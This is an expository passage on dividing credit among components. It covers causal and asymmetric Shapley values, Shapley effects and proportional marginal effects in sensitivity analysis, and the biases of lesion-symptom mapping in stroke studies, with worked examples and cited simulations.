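Frye and colleagues take that second route by dropping the axiom that interchangeable parts get equal shares. If the lever fully determines the valve, their positions carry the same information, so the axiom requires an equal split, but Frye and colleagues want to be able to credit the cause alone. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. The values can also be calculated with effects first, which gives the lever 0 and the valve 1.

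One study applied asymmetric Shapley values to a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It ordered age, sex, native country and race before eight other inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, at about 3% of the model's accuracy. The increase came from later inputs that sex helps to predict, such as occupation and weekly hours.

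Frye and colleagues calculate their scores by conditioning, so a feature can receive credit for a correlation without having any causal influence. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with obesity and sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Suppose the same genes cause both, and a model predicts hours of sleep from the apnoea alone. Conditioning still gives obesity a share of the credit, although changing a person's weight in this example would not affect the apnoea.

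Restricting the orders can also make the shares unstable. In the staircase light example, each of the two switches is equally likely to be up or down. When the light is on, the score is 1/2 above average and each switch gets 1/4. Adding an influence of strength zero from the first switch to the second changes nothing about the light, but the asymmetric shares jump to 0 and 1/2, because the second switch now always comes last and knowing the first switch's position alone doesn't change the expected score.

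### Credit for the links

More credit for the lever means less for the valve only because the method divides one total between them. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by giving credit to the links in the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. It compares the case being explained with a background case. Each link carries a value from one variable to the next, and while a link is switched off, the variable at its far end keeps using the background value. A link's credit is the change in the output when it is switched on, averaged over the permitted orders of switching on the links.

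In the chain, the links from lever to valve and from valve to flow each get a credit of 1, and the model's unused link from lever to flow gets 0. Any line that separates the start of the graph from the output crosses links whose credits add up to 1. The two sides of the dispute were measuring the same credit at different places. Breaking the dependence gives the shares at a line just before the output, (0, 1), while counting causes first gives the shares at a line just after the lever, (1, 0).

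Wang and colleagues object that causal Shapley values make an input look less important simply because the graph includes more of its effects. Suppose we add the rod that connects the lever to the valve as a third input. Setting any one of the three now raises the flow, so the lever's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although the lever works exactly as before. The credit on the lever's link stays at 1. However, credits on links no longer divide the outcome among the components. The lever and the valve each pass on a flow of 1, so their credits add up to 2, like the deficits of the torch's batteries.

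Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a model that predicts survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people in a US nutrition survey. For one person, conditioning made age look protective, although older people in the data died sooner. This happened because the person's magnesium level was typical of someone older, so learning their actual age after their magnesium level lowered the expected age, and the predicted risk fell with it. None of the other methods had this problem.

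In linear versions of the models, Shapley flow recovered both direct and indirect effects without error, while every other method made errors on at least one of them. But the researchers calculated the true indirect effects from the same causal graph they gave the method, so the result shows that the method works if the graph is right. They describe their graph for the survey as an oversimplification.

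### What a component adds of its own

In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing and colleagues credit a component only for what it adds to the influence of its causes. They write each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. They then repeatedly replace each cause with its own function until the outcome depends only on noise terms. Finally, they use the Shapley value to divide the outcome's variance or uncertainty among these terms.

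The lever gets all the credit because the valve copies it and has no noise of its own. If the valve is loose and its position also varies independently, it gets a share. For example, if the lever's variance is 3 and the valve's own noise adds 1, the lever accounts for 3/4 of the variance in the flow and the valve for 1/4. The investigator changes only the valve's noise rather than forcing the valve into a position, so the valve still follows the lever. Janzing and colleagues call this a structure-preserving intervention, because the variables keep their usual relationships.

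Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* that this measure violates a causal version of the axiom that interchangeable parts get equal credit. Setting the lever to 1 has the same effect on the flow as setting the valve to 1, but only the lever gets credit.

Using intrinsic contributions to study a network poses a more practical difficulty, because they show where variation enters the network, which may be far from the parts that process it. A neuron that passes on a signal unchanged would get no credit, even if a lesion there stopped the signal completely. In an artificial network without internal randomness, the input determines every neuron's activity, so the input would get all the credit and the neurons none.

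### Outcomes that nobody can rerun

An investigator can rerun a model with different inputs, but often can't rerun the process that produced real data. Jung and colleagues give the example of a streaming service that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts and software bugs each affect whether customers stay. Their do-Shapley values apply the formula for causal Shapley values to the real outcome instead of a model's prediction.

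The coalition scores then have to be estimated from records of what happened without any intervention. This is possible only if the causal graph rules out certain kinds of hidden common cause. Checking every coalition separately would take exponential time, so Jung and colleagues found a sufficient condition that a computer can check quickly. The condition is that no variable is connected to a variable it directly affects, either by a shared hidden cause or by a chain of variables in which each shares a hidden cause with the next.

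In tests on simulated data from three causal graphs, where the outcome depended mostly on one of three inputs, the best do-Shapley estimator ranked the inputs much as the true do-Shapley values did. Its rank correlations with the true values were 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same order. Conditioning gave −0.74, −0.28 and 0.52, so in two of the graphs its ranking was closer to the reverse of the true one. As in the other comparisons, the method that did best was also the one used to define the right answer. Still, the result shows that conditioning can be a very poor way to estimate what intervening would do.

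*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) uses Shapley values to explain why an outcome changed over time. It treats both the inputs and the mechanism that turns them into the outcome as components. Suppose someone worked 10 hours at $20 an hour last week and 12 hours at $30 this week, so their pay rose from $200 to $360. The hours are the input and the hourly rate is the mechanism. Changing the hours first adds $40, and changing them second adds $60, so their share of the $160 increase is the average, $50. The rate gets the other $110.

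Budhathoki and colleagues applied this to changes in people's earnings in the United States between surveys in 1976 and 1982, and described the results as sensible. An input that did not change, such as a person's education, always gets 0. The method breaks the dependence between inputs, so it wouldn't credit the pay rate for extra hours that someone worked because it rose.

### When the outcome is itself a cause

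Most of these methods assume that the outcome comes last in the causal order. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) examines a case where it does not. A doctor uses a patient's blood glucose reading and the carbohydrates the patient ate at breakfast to judge whether the patient has diabetes. Both diabetes and breakfast raise the reading, but breakfast has no effect on diabetes.

In the simulation, the probability of diabetes given a glucose reading of 140 is above 90% if the carbohydrate intake was 60, but below 3% if it was 100, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Conditioning therefore gives carbohydrates a negative share, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes. Causal Shapley values have the same fault here, because they explain the model's prediction, which falls when someone enters a higher carbohydrate intake.

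Do-Shapley values and intrinsic contributions both give zero to breakfast and to the glucose reading. That is correct for explaining what causes diabetes, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement is informative. A modified form of asymmetric Shapley values correctly gives all the credit to the reading. It is less consistent when there is an intermediate variable, because it gives credit to an input that affects the outcome through the intermediate but none to an input that the outcome affects through it.

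Martin and Haufe propose observing the input under study while setting the others by intervention. This also gives breakfast zero and the reading a positive share, but the shares no longer have to add up to the total. In real data on eight proteins, levels of the protein PKA were slightly higher when levels of another, PKC, were high. Conditioning on the other proteins blurred or reversed this relationship, while the new method preserved it. The study had no independent measure of the right answer.

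### Knowledge of the causal graph

The methods differ greatly in how much the investigator has to know beforehand.

| Method | Credit for lever and valve | What the investigator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the dependence | 0 and 1 | Nothing about how the inputs affect each other |
| Conditioning | 1/2 and 1/2 | How the inputs vary together, but not why |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1 and 0 | Some of the causal order, even a single known cause |
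| Causal Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | Some of the causal order, and whether inputs without an order share a hidden cause or affect each other |
| Shapley flow | 1 on each link | The complete graph |
| Do-Shapley values from records | 1/2 and 1/2 | The complete graph, including where there are hidden common causes |
| Martin and Haufe's method | 1/2 and 1/2 | The complete graph, with no hidden common causes |
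| Intrinsic contributions | 1 and 0 | The complete graph, and the function and noise behind each variable |

Software has made some of these methods easier to use, though none of these tools can check whether the graph is right. The package in *shapr* (2025) calculates both asymmetric and causal Shapley values once the user supplies a partial order. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) trains one causal model to supply all the coalition scores, which avoids deriving a separate formula for each. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that an exact calculation still needs every coalition unless the causal model allows a shortcut. The chain allows one, because the lever makes no further difference once the valve is set.

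An investigator who can knock out components directly can measure v(S) without a graph, because the remaining components respond on their own. The investigator needs the graph to determine whether a component affects the outcome directly or only through another component. In the chain, this requires jamming the lever while holding the valve at 1. The flow continues, which shows that the lever acts only through the valve.

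## Dividing the variance of a model's output among its inputs

The Shapley values for the bike rental model explained single predictions. Engineers and scientists who are unsure of a model's inputs often want to know which ones make the output vary when all of them vary over their whole plausible range. This is called global sensitivity analysis. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) lists several uses for it, including finding the inputs that matter most and those that an engineer can fix at one value with little effect on the output.

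The usual measure of how much an output varies is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, credit the statistician Art Owen with introducing the Shapley value to this field in 2014. The coalition score is the variance that the inputs in S explain:

v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S])

Here Y is the output, and E[Y | X_S] is the best prediction of Y from the inputs in S alone. This prediction is constant when S is empty, so v(none) is 0, and it equals Y when S contains every input, so v(all) is the whole variance of Y. An input's Shapley effect is its Shapley value for v, divided by the variance of Y.

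### Sobol indices

The older measures are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Each input has two:

first-order index of i = v(i) / v(all)

total index of i = [v(all) − v(all but i)] / v(all)

An input's first-order index is the fraction of the output's variance that the input explains by itself. Its total index is the fraction that stays unexplained when every other input is known. In a knockout study, the first-order index corresponds to what a part adds when it is added before any others, and the total index corresponds to the deficit from removing only that part.

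Suppose Y = X1 × X2, where the inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Y then has variance 1. Someone who knows that X1 is 3 still predicts 3 × 0 = 0, because X2 averages 0. The prediction is 0 for every value of X1, so v(X1) = 0, and v(X2) = 0 for the same reason. Knowing both inputs explains all the variance. The first-order indices are therefore both 0, the total indices are both 1, and the Shapley effects are both 1/2. These scores match the torch's because neither input explains any variance without the other.

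If the inputs are independent, the variance splits into nonnegative components, one for each set of inputs. A single input's component is the variance it explains alone. A pair's component is what the two explain together beyond their separate contributions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) cites Owen's proof that the Shapley effect splits each component equally among the inputs in its set. The first-order index counts only the input's own component, while the total index counts in full every component whose set includes the input. The Shapley effect therefore lies between them.

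For example, Y = X1 + X1 × X2 has a variance of 2, half of it from X1 alone and half from its interaction with X2. X1 has a first-order index of 1/2, a Shapley effect of 3/4 and a total index of 1. For X2, the same three measures are 0, 1/4 and 1/2.

### Correlated inputs

This decomposition fails when the inputs are correlated, because knowing one input gives information about others. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the example Y = X1 + X2. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, each has a total index of 1/2. If they are perfectly correlated, knowing one input reveals the other, so both total indices are 0 and both first-order indices are 1. The pair's component would then have to be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, but a fraction of the variance can't be negative.

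Two perfectly correlated inputs have the same scores as the picture's two hooks, because each backs up the other as a source of information. Independent inputs never back each other up in this sense, since a negative interaction term would require a negative variance component, and variances cannot be negative.

Some statisticians have extended the decomposition to dependent inputs. Owen and Prieur object that the extension does not cover even correlated, normally distributed inputs, and that it can give an input negative importance. An input that the model uses would then rank below one that has no effect on the output.

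Shapley effects avoid both problems. The shares always add up to 1, and none is negative because knowing more inputs never reduces the variance explained. Shapley effects also exist when some combinations of inputs are impossible. Owen and Prieur imagine predicting a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs. These two inputs can't vary independently, but v(S) is still well defined.

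*Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, by Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum, recommends Shapley effects for dependent inputs, after finding that the two Sobol indices can mislead even when used together. When inputs are dependent, the Shapley effect can also fall outside the range between the two indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives the example Y = X1 + X2 × X3, with X1 and X3 correlated. If each input has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.7, X3 has a first-order index of 0.245 and a total index of 0.255, but a Shapley effect of 0.29.

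A Shapley effect does not show whether an input's share of the variance comes from interaction or from correlation, as Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*.

### An input that the model does not use

Suppose Y = X1, and the model's listed inputs also include X2, which it doesn't use. Both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. X1 explains all the variance of Y. X2 explains 0.9² = 0.81 of it, because X2 predicts X1 fairly well.

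| | Comes first | Comes second | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.595 |
| X2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |

The unused input, X2, gets 40.5% of the variance, a result Herin and colleagues call "Shapley's joke". This is consistent with the axiom that a part that changes nothing gets zero, because X2 raises the score from 0 to 0.81 when it is added first.

Owen and Prieur defend equal shares in the extreme case, where each input determines the other. The output can then be written as a function of either X1 or X2 alone, and no one could tell from data which one the formula contains. If equal shares are right at a correlation of 1, it seems reasonable for the share of X2 to approach 1/2 as the correlation approaches 1. The share also has a practical meaning, since an engineer who can measure X2 but not X1 can still remove 81% of the uncertainty about the output.

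The defence is weaker if the aim is to learn how the model works, because changing X2 while holding X1 fixed would not change the output. Causal Shapley values can separate these cases, but only if we know what causes what. *Sensitivity of fission barrier heights to nuclear matter properties* (2026) uses Shapley effects for a nuclear model with correlated parameters, and warns that the correlations may produce shares with no physical meaning.

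Correlated inputs can also reduce one another's shares. Cho and Joseph add inputs that the formula Y = X1 + X2 does not use, all perfectly correlated with X1 and X2. With 100 inputs in total, each gets 1/100 of the variance, including X1 and X2.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues propose a different division, called proportional marginal effects. For two inputs, it divides the variance in proportion to their total indices. In the example, these are 0.19 for X1 and 0 for X2, so X1 gets all of the variance.

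For more inputs, the method averages over orders, as the Shapley value does, but gives the orders unequal weights. In each order, the inputs become unknown one at a time, and each is assigned the additional variance that its loss leaves unexplained. The weight of an order is proportional to 1 divided by the product of the total indices of the first input, the first two together, and so on. This favours orders that begin with inputs whose loss leaves little variance unexplained. In the example, all the weight falls on the order in which X2 becomes unknown first. Losing X2 leaves no variance unexplained because X1 is still known, and then losing X1 leaves all of it unexplained.

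Herin and colleagues prove that an unused input always has a proportional marginal effect of zero, provided that no input is an exact function of the others. An input with very little influence gets a very small share of the variance. In an example from Cho and Joseph, an input with a coefficient of 0.001 has a correlation of 0.9 with an input whose coefficient is 1. The first input's Shapley effect is 20%, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.00005%.

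The condition in the proof matters because, if X2 is an exact copy of X1, both total indices are 0, both orders get the same weight, and each input gets 1/2. The share of the unused input therefore jumps from 0 at a correlation of 0.999 to 1/2 at a correlation of 1, while the Shapley effect has no such jump.

Estimation errors can also hide an unused input. Herin and colleagues tested both methods on a model of a robot arm with four segments, using 2,000 random samples. The inputs were the four segment lengths and four joint angles, and the output was the distance from the shoulder to the end of the arm. The shoulder angle doesn't affect this distance, because it only rotates the whole arm. The length of the first segment received 35.4% of the variance under Shapley effects and 48% under proportional marginal effects. Herin and colleagues consider the proportional marginal ranking more decisive,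 and find it reassuring that no input received zero, since all eight appear in the formula.

But the first angle only turns the whole arm around the shoulder, which cannot change the distance, so its true proportional marginal effect is 0. The estimate was 4.9%, higher than the estimates for the lengths of the third and fourth segments, which do change the distance.

Cho and Joseph address this problem by first testing which inputs improve predictions. They calculate proportional marginal effects only for the inputs that pass and set the effects of the others to zero. This also saves time, because if 5 of 20 inputs pass, the final step considers 32 sets of inputs instead of about a million.

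Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, using a model of the radiation dose that CT scans deliver to the brain and bone marrow. The model has eight inputs, such as the patient's age and the scanner's settings, some of which depend on each other. The researchers concluded that the measures are complementary. An input with a large Shapley effect and a proportional marginal effect of zero is probably a proxy for another input.

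### The cost of an estimate

Investigators can sample random orders of the inputs, as they do with knockouts. If the inputs are independent, each order requires one run of the model per input, plus one. The investigator draws two random sets of input values and runs the model on the first set. The investigator then replaces the values in the first set with those from the second, one input at a time in the sampled order, and runs the model after each replacement. Half the squared difference between a new output and the first output equals, on average, the variance that remains when all inputs except the replaced ones are known. An input's share is the change in this quantity when that input is replaced, averaged over the sampled orders. With 11 inputs and 10,000 orders, this takes 120,000 runs.

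Correlated inputs make this harder, because exchanging values one at a time can produce impossible combinations, such as an egg-carrying male turtle. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains that the investigator must instead draw new values that are consistent with the values left unchanged. This takes the same number of runs, but drawing such values can be difficult.

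*Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) describes models that first draw an uncertain average load and then draw the actual load from it. Drawing values in that order is easy, but some coalitions require keeping the actual load fixed and drawing an average that could have produced it. For this, Hirono and Goda use a random walk that gradually settles into the right distribution. Stopping the walk early would bias the result, so they run a second, linked walk one step behind and use the differences between the two to cancel the bias.

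Rare failures add to the computation needed. According to Monteiro and colleagues, estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 10% by plain random sampling takes about 100 million runs. Earlier methods for dividing the variance of such failures typically handled fewer than 10 correlated inputs. Monteiro and colleagues' method is for larger models and needs only one sample of failures, which an engineer may already have from estimating the failure probability.

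### Inspecting a weld with ultrasound

Iooss and Prieur applied Shapley effects to a simulation from the French electricity company EDF. The simulation models how ultrasound travels through a 40 mm thick steel weld and outputs the strength of the echo from a defect. The 11 uncertain inputs were four elastic coefficients and the orientation of the metal's grains in seven regions of the weld. The orientations depend on one another because of how the weld forms, with correlations as high as 0.96.

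The simulation was slow, so Iooss and Prieur could run it only 500 times. They used the results to fit a metamodel, a fast statistical approximation that accounted for 87% of the variation in the simulation's output. They then sampled 10,000 orderings of the inputs, which required about 300,000 runs of the metamodel.

The grain orientations in two regions had Shapley effects above 20% each, and the orientation in a third had an effect of 11%. Five other inputs had effects between 6% and 8%, and the remaining three, all elastic coefficients, had effects below 3%. The 95% confidence intervals were about 4 percentage points wide, too wide to rank the five inputs between 6% and 8%.

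Iooss and Prieur then fixed the three weakest inputs at their average values. The variance of the metamodel's output fell by 5.3%, close to 6%, the sum of the three Shapley effects. This supports fixing those inputs, but the test was easy because the three coefficients were independent of each other and of all the other inputs. It did not test how the method divides variance among correlated inputs.

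An earlier study of the same weld treated all the inputs as independent and found one of these three coefficients influential, with an index above 9%. Iooss and Prieur take the difference as evidence that correlations matter. It may also reflect the choice of measure, because the earlier study used total Sobol indices.

### Varying an input and removing a part

Varying inputs can give different shares from knocking out parts, even for the same system. Suppose each part of the four two-part systems has an equal chance of working or being out, independently of the other.

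| System | Shares from knockouts | First-order indices | Total indices | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive pair (pumps) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| Series pair (batteries) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Backup pair (hooks) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Brake pair (silencer A, fan B) | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

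Pump A moves 60% of the water but accounts for 69% of the variance, because variance depends on the squares of the amounts. The torch, the picture and the telephone call have identical results in every variance column. In each, one of the four combinations of parts gives a different outcome from the other three, and the variance does not depend on which combination that is or whether the outcome is good or bad. The variance columns therefore do not show that the fan is harmful.

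The shares also depend on how much each part varies. If battery A works half the time and battery B works 99% of the time, A gets 98.5% of the variance in the torch's light and B gets 1.5%, although the torch needs both equally. A battery that never failed would get no share. The biologist Richard Lewontin criticised the analysis of variance in genetics on similar grounds.

In engineering models, sensitivity to each input also depends on the range the inputs cover. *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) examines a standard flood model separately for cases with and without flooding. About two thirds of the total sensitivity moves from some inputs to others between these cases, both for the depth of the water and for the amount by which it overtops the dyke.

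Variance is also only one way to measure variation. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) analyses 50,000 runs of HYMOD, a model that predicts river flow from rainfall, and scores how well each run matches the measured flow. One parameter accounts for more of the score's variance, which comes mostly from a minority of very bad runs, but another has more effect on the typical run. The parameter for slow underground flow has a total index of only 0.004 because the score depends mainly on flood peaks, which other parts of the model control, so the low index does not show that slow flow is unimportant to the river.

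## Inferring function from naturally occurring brain damage

Neurologists can't choose which regions of a person's brain to knock out, so they compare patients in whom disease has already destroyed different regions. Disease often destroys several regions together, so a region that plays no part in a function can receive much of the credit for it. Similarly, when a model's inputs are correlated, an input that the model does not use can receive much of the credit for its output.

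The standard method is voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping. Researchers align each patient's brain scan to a common template and divide it into voxels, cubes typically one or two millimetres across. At each voxel, they compare the test scores of patients who have damage there with those of patients who don't. The voxels where the difference is statistically significant, after correction for the many comparisons, form a map of the tissue that seems necessary for the function.

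Each comparison covers one voxel and ignores the rest of the brain. This is a problem because most of these studies use stroke patients, in whom damage at one voxel is related to damage at others. In the most common kind of stroke, a blocked artery cuts off blood to the tissue it supplies, so the shape of the damage follows the blood vessels.

### An irrelevant region that looks critical

Suppose speech depends on area A, and losing either half of A impairs it. Area B has nothing to do with speech, but the same artery supplies it. Ten patients have lost B and the front half of A, ten have lost B and the back half of A, and twenty have had strokes elsewhere. The first twenty have impaired speech and the other twenty do not. All twenty impaired patients have damage in B, but only ten have damage at any given voxel in A. A voxel-by-voxel lesion map will therefore show B as more important than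 A.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large such errors are in practice. They collected scans of 581 people with recent strokes but simulated the deficits, because nobody knows the location of a real function well enough to check a map against it. They assumed that a function depended on a single voxel, so every patient whose lesion included that voxel counted as having the deficit. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from that voxel to the centre of the area that the analysis identified. They repeated this for all 90,469 voxels that at least four of the strokes had damaged.

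The average error was 15.7 mm, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe of the brain. The errors tended to shift the inferred locations of functions from the cortex to the white matter beneath it, and towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches.

In these simulations, the identified area always included the true voxel, and the error came from taking the area's centre as the location. The centre of a large area can be far from the true voxel, so the 15.7 mm error partly reflects how large the areas were. But the error was still 15.2 mm when Mah and colleagues made functions depend on whole regions and used the single most significant voxel instead of the centre.

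They also simulated a function that depends on two regions, Brodmann areas 39 and 44 on a traditional numbered map of the cortex. Area 39 is in the parietal lobe and area 44 is in the frontal lobe. Researchers have proposed both as sites where damage causes spatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. In the simulation, damage to at least a fifth of either area caused the deficit 90% of the time. The standard analysis placed the centre of the critical region in the superior temporal gyrus, a fold of the temporal lobe that is outside both areas.

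An earlier study of real patients had located neglect in that same fold. Mah and colleagues show by simulation that we should expect this result if the true sites are areas 39 and 44, so we cannot use it to decide between the two accounts. They do not claim that the earlier study was wrong or that areas 39 and 44 are the true sites.

### More patients

A larger sample reduces random error, but not the bias caused by the anatomy of arteries. If every group in the speech example were ten times as large, all the patients with impaired speech would still have damage in B, and half of them would have damage at any given voxel in A, so the wrong answer would only become more statistically significant. Repeating the study in another hospital would not help either, because its patients' arteries are arranged in much the same way.

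Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, make the same point with an imaginary disease that destroys single voxels at random. Voxel-by-voxel mapping would work for this disease, and would become more precise with every additional patient. The method fails for strokes because of the structure of the lesions, and would fail even if the brain's organisation were simple.

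Simulations with different sample sizes give more mixed results. In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026) ran 384,780 simulated analyses on scans from 959 stroke survivors. With larger samples, the analyses found more of the true target, but a larger share of the voxels they identified lay outside it. Moore and colleagues also report that a 2021 simulation study by Ivanova and colleagues found smaller location errors in larger samples. Both results are compatible with a persistent bias, since a larger sample can remove random error but leave systematic error.

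### Regions that the maps miss

Lesion-symptom mapping can also miss regions that a function needs. In a series pair, damage to either part causes the deficit, so many patients with an intact part A will still have the deficit because they have lost part B. This weakens the statistical link between A and the deficit. The link is also weak in a backup pair, where many patients who have lost A will perform normally because B still works. Only the few who have lost both parts will have the deficit.

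Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2018), in *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses*, found a case of the first kind among 359 people with strokes in the left half of the brain. They looked for damage that makes it hard to find the word for a pictured object. The first analysis identified a temporal and a frontal region. When they excluded everyone with substantial damage to either region and analysed the remaining 127 patients, they found a third region, in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. The first analysis had missed it because many patients with an intact putamen had word-finding trouble from temporal or frontal damage.

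Damage to the putamen had a modest effect. Of the 13 remaining patients with damage there, 3 met the criteria for the deficit, compared with 6 of the other 114. Even damage to the two regions from the first analysis predicted the deficit poorly in individual patients. The deficit affected 18 of the 68 patients with mainly frontal damage, 10 of the 23 with mainly temporal damage, and 48 of the 71 with heavy damage to both. This could mean that each region partly compensates for the loss of the other, but patients with heavy damage to both also tend to have larger strokes, which may have caused the deficit by destroying something else.

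Xu and colleagues consider missed regions the lesser problem because studying more patients will eventually reveal them. That is true in principle, but 359 patients is already a large sample for this field.

### Correcting for the size of the lesion

A large stroke is more likely than a small one both to cause a deficit and to damage any given voxel. A voxel damaged mainly by large strokes can therefore look important when it is not. Many researchers try to prevent this by statistically removing the effect of each patient's total lesion volume.

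Simulations suggest that the correction often helps. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, reused the 581 scans and divided the brain into 41 Brodmann areas. When one area was critical, correcting for lesion size raised the proportion of areas that lesion-symptom mapping classified correctly from 48% to 71%. Moore and colleagues had the best results with a milder correction, which divides each voxel's damage score by the square root of the patient's total lesion volume. With this correction, the maps covered an average of 49% of the true target, compared with 42% without correction, and contained proportionally fewer false voxels.

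Mah and colleagues object to correcting for lesion size because size depends on location. Strokes that reach the cortex are usually larger than those confined to deeper tissue. If only large strokes reach a certain area, then correcting for lesion size also removes much of the effect of damage to that area. The correction therefore understates the effect of damage to cortical areas. Zavaglia and colleagues cite one study in which the correction made the bias worse and another that found it unnecessary when the test score is unrelated to lesion volume.

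The average benefit seems real, but an investigator can't tell from a single number per patient which other regions the stroke destroyed. In the speech example, all twenty patients with impaired speech could have lesions of the same size, and then the correction would not help separate A from B.

### Considering all regions together

Methods that test one location at a time are called univariate. Multivariate methods instead use the damage to every region at once to predict each patient's score. If a few patients have lost only one of regions A and B, a multivariate method can use their data to identify which region matters. When Mah and colleagues trained a multivariate classifier on their simulation of areas 39 and 44, it gave the most weight to voxels in the two correct areas.

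Zavaglia and colleagues tested this more systematically, with two univariate and two multivariate methods. The univariate methods were lesion-symptom mapping and a simple correlation between damage and score. One multivariate method used machine learning to predict the scores and measured how much worse the predictions became without each area. The other was MSA, which used a predictor to estimate scores for combinations of damage that no patient had. Accuracy is the percentage of the 41 areas that a method correctly classified as contributing or not.

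| Simulated function | Correlation | Lesion-symptom mapping | Machine learning | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 33% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| One area, graded | 29% | 46% | 96% | 95% |
| Two areas, both needed, all-or-nothing | 22% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Two areas, either enough, all-or-nothing | 39% | 47% | 98% | 93% |
| Two areas, graded, scores multiplied | 19% | 33% | 53% | 59% |
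| Two areas, graded, scores averaged | 19% | 33% | 52% | 64% |

The univariate methods nearly always found the true areas, but they also identified many others. When the only true area was all-or-nothing, lesion-symptom mapping wrongly included about 21 of the 40 irrelevant areas. Its accuracy was 48%, whereas a method that identified no areas at all would have scored 98%.

The multivariate methods got perfect scores on an easy test. In the all-or-nothing simulation with one area, a patient's score was 1 if that area counted as intact and 0 if it counted as damaged, so the predictor only had to find the one column of the data that matched the scores exactly. Adding random noise to 10% of the patients' scores made this harder, but both multivariate methods still reached 98%.

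The univariate methods did much worse when two areas contributed in proportion to how much of each was intact. Zavaglia and colleagues call the areas synergistic when these proportions are multiplied and redundant when they are averaged, although averaging makes the contributions additive rather than making the areas backups for each other. Both multivariate methods found the true areas but also gave some credit to many irrelevant ones. Most of these false contributions were small, and together they came to between 8% and 19% on a normalized measure of error, compared with 87% to 89% for the univariate methods. The multivariate methods may therefore still rank areas usefully even when they list too many as contributing.

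Zavaglia and colleagues also prepared the training data for the multivariate methods in two or three ways and kept the most accurate results. If they judged accuracy against the known answer, a researcher with real patients could not select results this way.

Other comparisons favour multivariate methods less clearly. Ivanova and colleagues tested five univariate and eight multivariate methods on simulated and real data. As Zavaglia and colleagues acknowledge, Ivanova's group found no clear overall advantage for the multivariate methods. According to Moore and colleagues, Ivanova's group concluded that both kinds can assign a function to the wrong part of the brain.

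Moore and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with targets much smaller than most Brodmann areas, spheres about two centimetres across. Their multivariate method identified fewer false voxels than matched univariate analyses, but it covered 15% of the target, compared with 24%. Of the voxels it identified, 94% lay outside the target, compared with 98.5% for the matched univariate analyses and 84% for the best univariate design. Moore and colleagues did not test MSA, and finding the right voxels is harder than choosing among 41 areas, so these results do not contradict the high accuracy in the table. They do suggest that this accuracy is weak evidence of how precisely any method can locate a function.

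### From simulated to real deficits

Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, compared simulated and real deficits in the same 180 stroke patients using the lasso, a multivariate method designed to predict scores from as few regions as possible. They drew 100 random samples of 120 patients and recorded which of 116 regions the lasso selected in each. When they simulated a deficit from damage to one region, the lasso found that region almost perfectly. When they used the patients' real scores for attention and for copying or constructing shapes, the selected regions changed drastically from sample to sample.

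They suggest several explanations. The samples may have been too small, or the real deficits may come from damage to many regions, so that no short list of regions is right. Correlated damage could also be responsible. If a stroke usually destroys five regions together, each of the five predicts the deficit about equally well, and small differences between samples determine which one the lasso selects.

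Sperber and Umarova argue that multivariate methods identify damage that predicts a deficit, which is not necessarily the damage that causes it. They cite a finding that a few dozen patterns account for nearly all the variation in damage across more than 900,000 voxels. A method can separate the effects of damage to two regions only if enough patients have damage to one but not the other.

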